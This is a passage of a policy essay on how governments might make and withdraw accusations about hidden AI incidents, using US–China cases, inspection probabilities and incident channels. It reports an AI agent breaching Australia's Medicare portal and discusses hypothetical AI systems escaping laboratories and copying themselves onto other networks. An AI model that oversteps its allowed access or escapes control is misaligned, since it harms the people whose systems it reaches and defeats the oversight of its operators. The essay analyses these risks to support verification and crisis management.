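The story relies on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said the report had "almost started a war." That is one person's opinion, and China might only have protested if the ship had been boarded. But an armed boarding in wartime would have been much more dangerous than the search of the Yinhe, which China had agreed to.

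A's accusation against B could easily begin in the same way. A's analysts misread a message between two engineers. A chatbot could make that mistake for them and present it in the confident style of a finished report. Analysts are reportedly under growing pressure to use AI to send out reports faster, and US officials told CNN that the military had run into false AI output on other occasions.

The Chinese response was fairly mild. In Feng's article, published by the state-run Global Times, the political scientist Shen Yi called cooperation on AI safety a practical requirement for managing crises. A former industry researcher recommended the old practice of checking intelligence against several sources. Social media users were harsher. The Global Times' *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), a report in Chinese, described some who thought the US military was blaming AI for its own analysts' weaknesses.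 It also mentioned the false claims about Iraq's weapons and the mistaken bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, but not the Yinhe case, which is a closer parallel.

The Chinese report also said the ship was supposedly taking the components to Iran. According to The Straits Times, CNN had not said where the ship was going. If The Straits Times is right, the story had gained a new detail within hours.

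China had less to resent than in 1993. The United States had not accused it in public, no crew had waited for weeks at sea, and President Xi Jinping was about to visit Washington. Catching a false charge early probably prevents most of the damage, because the public has not come to believe it and the accused state has suffered little humiliation.

This near miss involved an error by an AI system, but the charge was about nuclear components. The Yinhe and Kara Sea accusations did not involve AI. Any estimate of the damage from A's accusation therefore has to rely on cases that only partly resemble it.

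### Why B could not easily clear itself

Seismic stations in several countries recorded the Kara Sea tremor, and inspectors at Dammam could open the Yinhe's containers. But most of the evidence about an AI incident would be on computers that B controls.

The most useful evidence would be the logs, which record what a system did, and the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. But B could have edited the logs, and even an innocent B would have good reason to keep the weights secret, because anyone who obtained them could run the model. Shen told the Global Times that cooperation need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Rivals may refuse to cooperate on any other terms, but these terms exclude much of what outsiders would need to see to clear B.

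B would also have to show that nothing had happened at any of its data centers. Suppose it has declared 20 of them, and an observer sees a 30 percent chance that it is hiding an incident at one of its sites. If *m* is the chance that inspectors would miss a real incident, the observer's belief after a clean inspection is:

0.30 × *m* / (0.30 × *m* + 0.70)

The table shows the result of three inspections, with invented figures throughout.

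| Inspection | Chance of missing a real incident | Observer's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of the 20 sites, with no chance of missing anything there | 75% | 24% |
| All 20 sites, missing one incident in five | 20% | 8% |
| The same, but with a 30% chance that any incident was at an undeclared site | 44% | 16% |

In the last case, B has opened every site it has declared, and the observer is still half as suspicious as before. More visits to the same sites would help only a little. Electricity records and chip purchases might reveal a large undeclared data center, but they could miss a single model, which can run on far fewer machines than it took to train.

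B's one advantage is that the payments failure happened in public. The banks, the software supplier and foreign card companies would have their own records of it. If those records showed that the network began to fail a minute after the faulty update arrived, B would not have to ask anyone to trust its laboratory logs. An escaped system would probably also have used computers in other countries, whose owners could look for traces of it. These outside records are the nearest equivalent to the Norwegian seismic data.

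Without an outage, there would be no such records. If A had accused B of hiding an AI system's failed attempt to escape from a laboratory, B could offer little evidence except its own files. So B might find it hardest to disprove accusations that allege the least actual harm.

B could prepare for this by having its laboratories give a neutral organization a cryptographic hash of their logs each day, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Inspectors could later recompute the code to check whether anyone had edited the logs since that day. But they could not tell whether the laboratories had recorded everything.

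### Why people would believe the charge

People have good reason to think AI incidents can stay hidden for months. In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

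The ship episode is another example. It happened in the spring, and the public learned of it from journalists in September. If China had announced in June that the US military was keeping quiet about a dangerous AI error, the accusation would have been true.

Cases like these make people think a new accusation is more likely to be true before they have seen any evidence. In an earlier calculation, an observer in a third country started at 5 percent and thought A was ten times as likely to accuse B if the charge was true than if it was false. The table compares her with an observer who has read about several late disclosures and starts at 15 percent, with the other assumptions unchanged.

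| | Starts at 5% | Starts at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| After A's accusation | 34% | 64% |
| After a retraction that seems honest | 4% | 13% |
| After a retraction that seems diplomatic | 21% | 47% |

The second observer now thinks the charge is probably true, although A has shown her no more evidence than it showed the first. A convincing retraction returns both observers to roughly their original views, but a doubtful one leaves the second thinking the charge is about as likely to be true as false.

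The Medicare breach also shows how an accuser could be right about an incident and wrong about the concealment. A government may not know what has happened inside the companies it regulates, such as OpenAI. If Australia had publicly accused the United States of hiding the breach, it would have needed evidence that somebody in Washington knew about it. A's claim that B's leaders had known since the first evening needed the same kind of evidence. That claim was probably the weakest part of the charge and the part most likely to anger B.

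### The channel for AI incidents

A government that suspects a hidden AI incident can ask the other government about it before going public. The United States and China have agreed to create a channel that might be used for this.

In May 2026, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). He described this as a channel for communication, not anything like a treaty. As of the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

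The two presidents met in Washington later that week. On September 25, the White House announced the outcome in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted it as saying that the countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." SI stands for "super intelligence," which President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence." ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

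That sentence omits the most important details. It does not define an incident, name the offices that would send and receive messages, or set a deadline for a reply. It also leaves unclear whether a government may only report its own incidents or may also ask about a suspected incident in the other country. In March, A would have needed to be able to ask.

At the end of September, China and the United States had agreed to build the channel but had not yet built it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). According to the fact sheet, another round of the AI dialogue would take place by November 2026, which Yonhap took to mean the presidents' expected meeting in Shenzhen that month.

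Each side would need both an engineer and a senior official at its end, because a question about a server log needs an engineer to answer it, and only a senior official can promise that the accuser will drop the matter. At an earlier US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

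A channel would mainly help by letting B share technical details that it would never publish, and by letting A drop a suspicion without embarrassment. In March, B's engineers could have sent A the time of the faulty update through one within a day or two. A channel would not make B's bare denials much more persuasive.

The channel could also make a false charge worse. If both countries had promised to report serious incidents, A would in effect accuse B of breaking an agreement as well as hiding an accident. B would resent this more, and people in A who opposed cooperation with B would have a new argument.

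### How long each kind of damage might last

Suppose A's president withdraws the whole charge on March 23, including the claim of concealment, and explains the faulty update and the misread message. There has been no war, and A has imposed no sanctions. The table gives a rough range for each kind of damage, counting only damage that would not have occurred without the accusation. These ranges are judgments, because nobody has measured such a case.

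| Damage | Likely duration | What could make it last longer |
|---|---|---|
| False belief in third countries | A few weeks to a year | A real accident in B |
| False belief in A | One to five years, in a shrinking minority | Politicians who call the retraction insincere |
| Worse opinion of B | A few weeks to a year | More accusations of the same kind |
| Uncorrected official assessments | One to four years in documents still in use | Nobody recalling the original reports |
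| Reduced cooperation by B | A few months to three years | No apology, or officials who keep hinting at the charge |
| B's memory of the accusation | 20 to 30 years or more | New disputes in which B finds it useful |

Experiments and polls differ greatly on how long false belief lasts. In experiments, a correction loses about half its effect within two or three weeks, but belief in the false claim usually fades too. Judging by the experiments, little false belief would remain after a few months in countries where few people have a reason to keep discussing B.

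The polls about Iraq suggest a much slower decline. Half of Americans believed in July 2006 that Iraq had had the weapons, and 22 percent still did in March 2018. The two polls used different questions, so they are a poor measure of the trend, but taken literally they imply that belief halved about every ten years. At that rate, if 20 percent of people in A still believed the charge after the retraction (an invented figure), 10 percent would a decade later.

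That rate is probably too slow for A's case. Most Americans did not think their government had withdrawn the claim, and the war kept Iraq in the news for years. A clear statement from A's president after three weeks should work better, so one to five years seems reasonable. If A's leaders withdrew the charge grudgingly, the Iraq figures would be a better guide.

The evidence on opinion of B covers only two days, so the upper end of that range is mostly a guess. An echo of 2 to 4 points in a neutral country would be hard to see in polls. If people's ratings of B typically vary by about 25 points, and pollsters question 1,000 people before the accusation and another 1,000 afterwards, the margin of error for the change is about 2.2 points. A 2-point echo would fall within that margin from the start, and other news about B would soon hide a larger one. People may stay more willing to believe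 the next charge even after their opinion of B recovers.

The range for official assessments comes from two cases. The fabricator's information about Iraq was still in use after almost a year, and the Kara Sea suspicion still appeared in a briefing for Congress after more than three years. Both are failures that somebody later noticed, so typical durations may be shorter. Archived documents can last indefinitely, but they do harm only when someone uses them.

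AI tools may bring old documents back into use more often. The analyst in the ship case used a chatbot to combine material from different sources. An analyst who asked a similar tool about the safety record of B's laboratories in 2029 might get a summary that drew on A's reports from early March. If the retraction was in a separate file that the tool did not retrieve, the analyst would have no sign that anything was wrong.

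B's grievance needs two ranges because a government can remember an insult long after it has resumed cooperation. A Chinese diplomat was still telling the story of the Yinhe nearly two decades later, and the press repeated it after 31 years. But China adopted new controls on chemical exports a little over two years after the search. If the accuser promptly explained and apologized, B might be willing to discuss AI incidents again within months, though it could still bring up the false charge in any later dispute.

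A few months without cooperation could matter more in AI than it did in chemical exports. Models change quickly, and a real accident might happen while B is refusing to answer A's questions.

### How to make a charge that can be withdrawn

A could have prevented much of this damage in the way it made its accusation on March 2.

It should have stated its confidence in each claim separately. Suppose A's analysts were 98 percent sure that payments had failed, thought there was a 60 percent chance that an AI system from B's laboratory was responsible if they had, and a 50 percent chance that B's leaders were hiding this if it was. The chance that the whole charge was true would be:

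0.98 × 0.60 × 0.50 ≈ 0.29

Each step in the charge has at least an even chance of being true, but the charge as a whole is probably false. Someone who heard a single confident announcement could not have known this.

Confidence about location needs the same care, which the CIA's alert about the Kara Sea tremor lacked. For an AI incident, location means the laboratory, the system and whoever was running it. A might be sure that some AI agent had attacked the payment network without knowing whose it was. A should also tell its decision-makers whether an AI tool helped with the assessment, and whether a person had checked the tool's answer against the original intercepts. Asking that question stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, but only after the planes had taken off.

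The accuser should also name in advance the evidence that would make it withdraw the charge. On March 2, A could have promised to drop the charge if the payment network's records showed that an ordinary software update had caused the failure. It could also have promised to say by March 16 whether it still believed the charge. Such promises would have made it harder for A's analysts to dismiss every innocent explanation as a cover story, as American analysts did with Iraq's aluminum tubes. A deadline would also have kept people from taking A's silence as confirmation.

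This is risky because B would then know exactly what to forge. A can reduce the risk by choosing evidence that B does not control, such as the records of a foreign card company. It can also keep some of its tests from the public and describe them in advance to an allied government or a legislative committee, which could later check whether A had kept its word.

When A withdraws the charge, it should give the true cause if it knows, because an alternative explanation was the most effective remedy in the laboratory. If it does not know, it should explain how its analysts went wrong and leave the cause open, since a second guess might also be wrong. A should also say explicitly that it has no evidence that B hid anything.

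The withdrawal should come from someone of the same rank as the person who made the charge, and should reach the same people. If A's president accused B on television, a written statement from a deputy spokesperson will not reach most of the audience and will make A look half-hearted. Every agency and ally that received the original report should get a recall notice with the same priority. The notice should also appear in the text of the original report, so that any person or AI tool that finds the report later also finds the correction.

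If A raised its suspicion only through an incident channel, it should withdraw it there. If A made the charge publicly, it should withdraw it publicly, because a private message might satisfy some of B's officials but leave newspaper readers thinking that A still stood by the charge.

### Rivals who already distrust each other

A skeptic could reply that these precautions are hardly worth the trouble, because rival governments believe each other so little that one more false charge makes no difference.

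Relations between the United States and China give this view some support. In July 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman accused the United States of using cybersecurity as a pretext to smear China (Quanzhou Net, *外交部：奉劝有关国家不要沦为美方散布虚假信息帮凶*, 2026). The COSCO group grew out of the company that owned the Yinhe, and on September 2 a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected a claim by US officials that its ships carry hidden devices for gathering intelligence (Li and Li, *美方诬“中国在境外搜集情报”遭驳斥*, 2026). A week later, the Foreign Ministry rejected an American charge that Chinese AI companies had copied US technology (China Central Television, *外交部：希望美方不要对中国进行不实指责和抹黑*, 2026).

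These denials are similar, and China would probably have issued them whether or not the charges were true. Yet the White House announced the incident channel about two weeks after the last one, so routine accusations evidently do not stop the two governments from working together when they want to.

But the same sequence shows that the two governments have some trust to lose. The channel will be useful only if each government takes the other's messages seriously enough to look into them, and even a little trust can be enough for that.

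Suppose that A later warns B, correctly, that a system has escaped from one of B's private laboratories. B's officials think there is a 2 percent chance of this at any given time, and will search the laboratories if their estimate rises above 5 percent. (These figures are invented.) If they think A is five times as likely to send such a warning when it is true as when it is false, the warning raises their estimate to 9 percent and they search, even though they still think it is probably false. If the false charge of March has made them think A is only twice as likely, their estimate rises to 4 percent and they do nothing.

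The objection also covers only the two governments. People in third countries may have no settled view of either side. The next time A warns its allies that a system has escaped, they may have to decide whether to disconnect their networks, and A needs them to believe the warning.

### Whether caution would silence true warnings

A more serious objection is that fear of making a mistake could keep governments quiet about a real escape. Robert Gates worried about this after the Yinhe search. A week spent checking could do much more harm with a system that can copy itself onto other computers than with a ship that took six weeks to reach the Gulf.

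This is a good argument against waiting for certainty, but A has more options than silence and a public accusation. It can ask B privately. It can also warn other countries about the technical threat, telling them what to look for and what to disconnect, without blaming anyone. Each further step is worth taking if:

chance that the suspicion is right > extra damage if wrong / (extra damage if wrong + extra harm avoided if right)

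The table applies this rule to three steps, with invented values on a common scale.

| Step | Extra harm avoided if right | Extra damage if wrong | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask B privately | 60 | 2 | 3% |
| Warn other countries without blaming anyone | 20 | 6 | 23% |
| Publicly accuse B of causing and hiding the incident | 10 | 30 | 75% |

With these values, A should contact B on a slight suspicion and warn other countries well before it thinks the suspicion is probably right. Only the public accusation has to wait for strong evidence. The ordering depends on most of the safety benefit coming from getting the system shut down and protecting other networks. That seems right for most escapes, since a bank can block an attack without knowing who hid the incident.

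A reliable practice of withdrawing false charges would also let governments make accusations sooner. If a prompt and full retraction cut the extra damage of a false accusation from 30 to 15, a government would need to be 60 percent sure before accusing, rather than 75 percent.

The objection is strongest when B is hiding something. A private question could then give B time to delete its logs, as the CIA feared in the Yinhe case. B might also refuse to shut the system down until other governments press it to, and they may not do so unless A accuses B publicly. A might therefore have to make the accusation on evidence that could turn out to be wrong. It could first ask the foreign companies involved to preserve their records, which would help to prove the charge or clear B.
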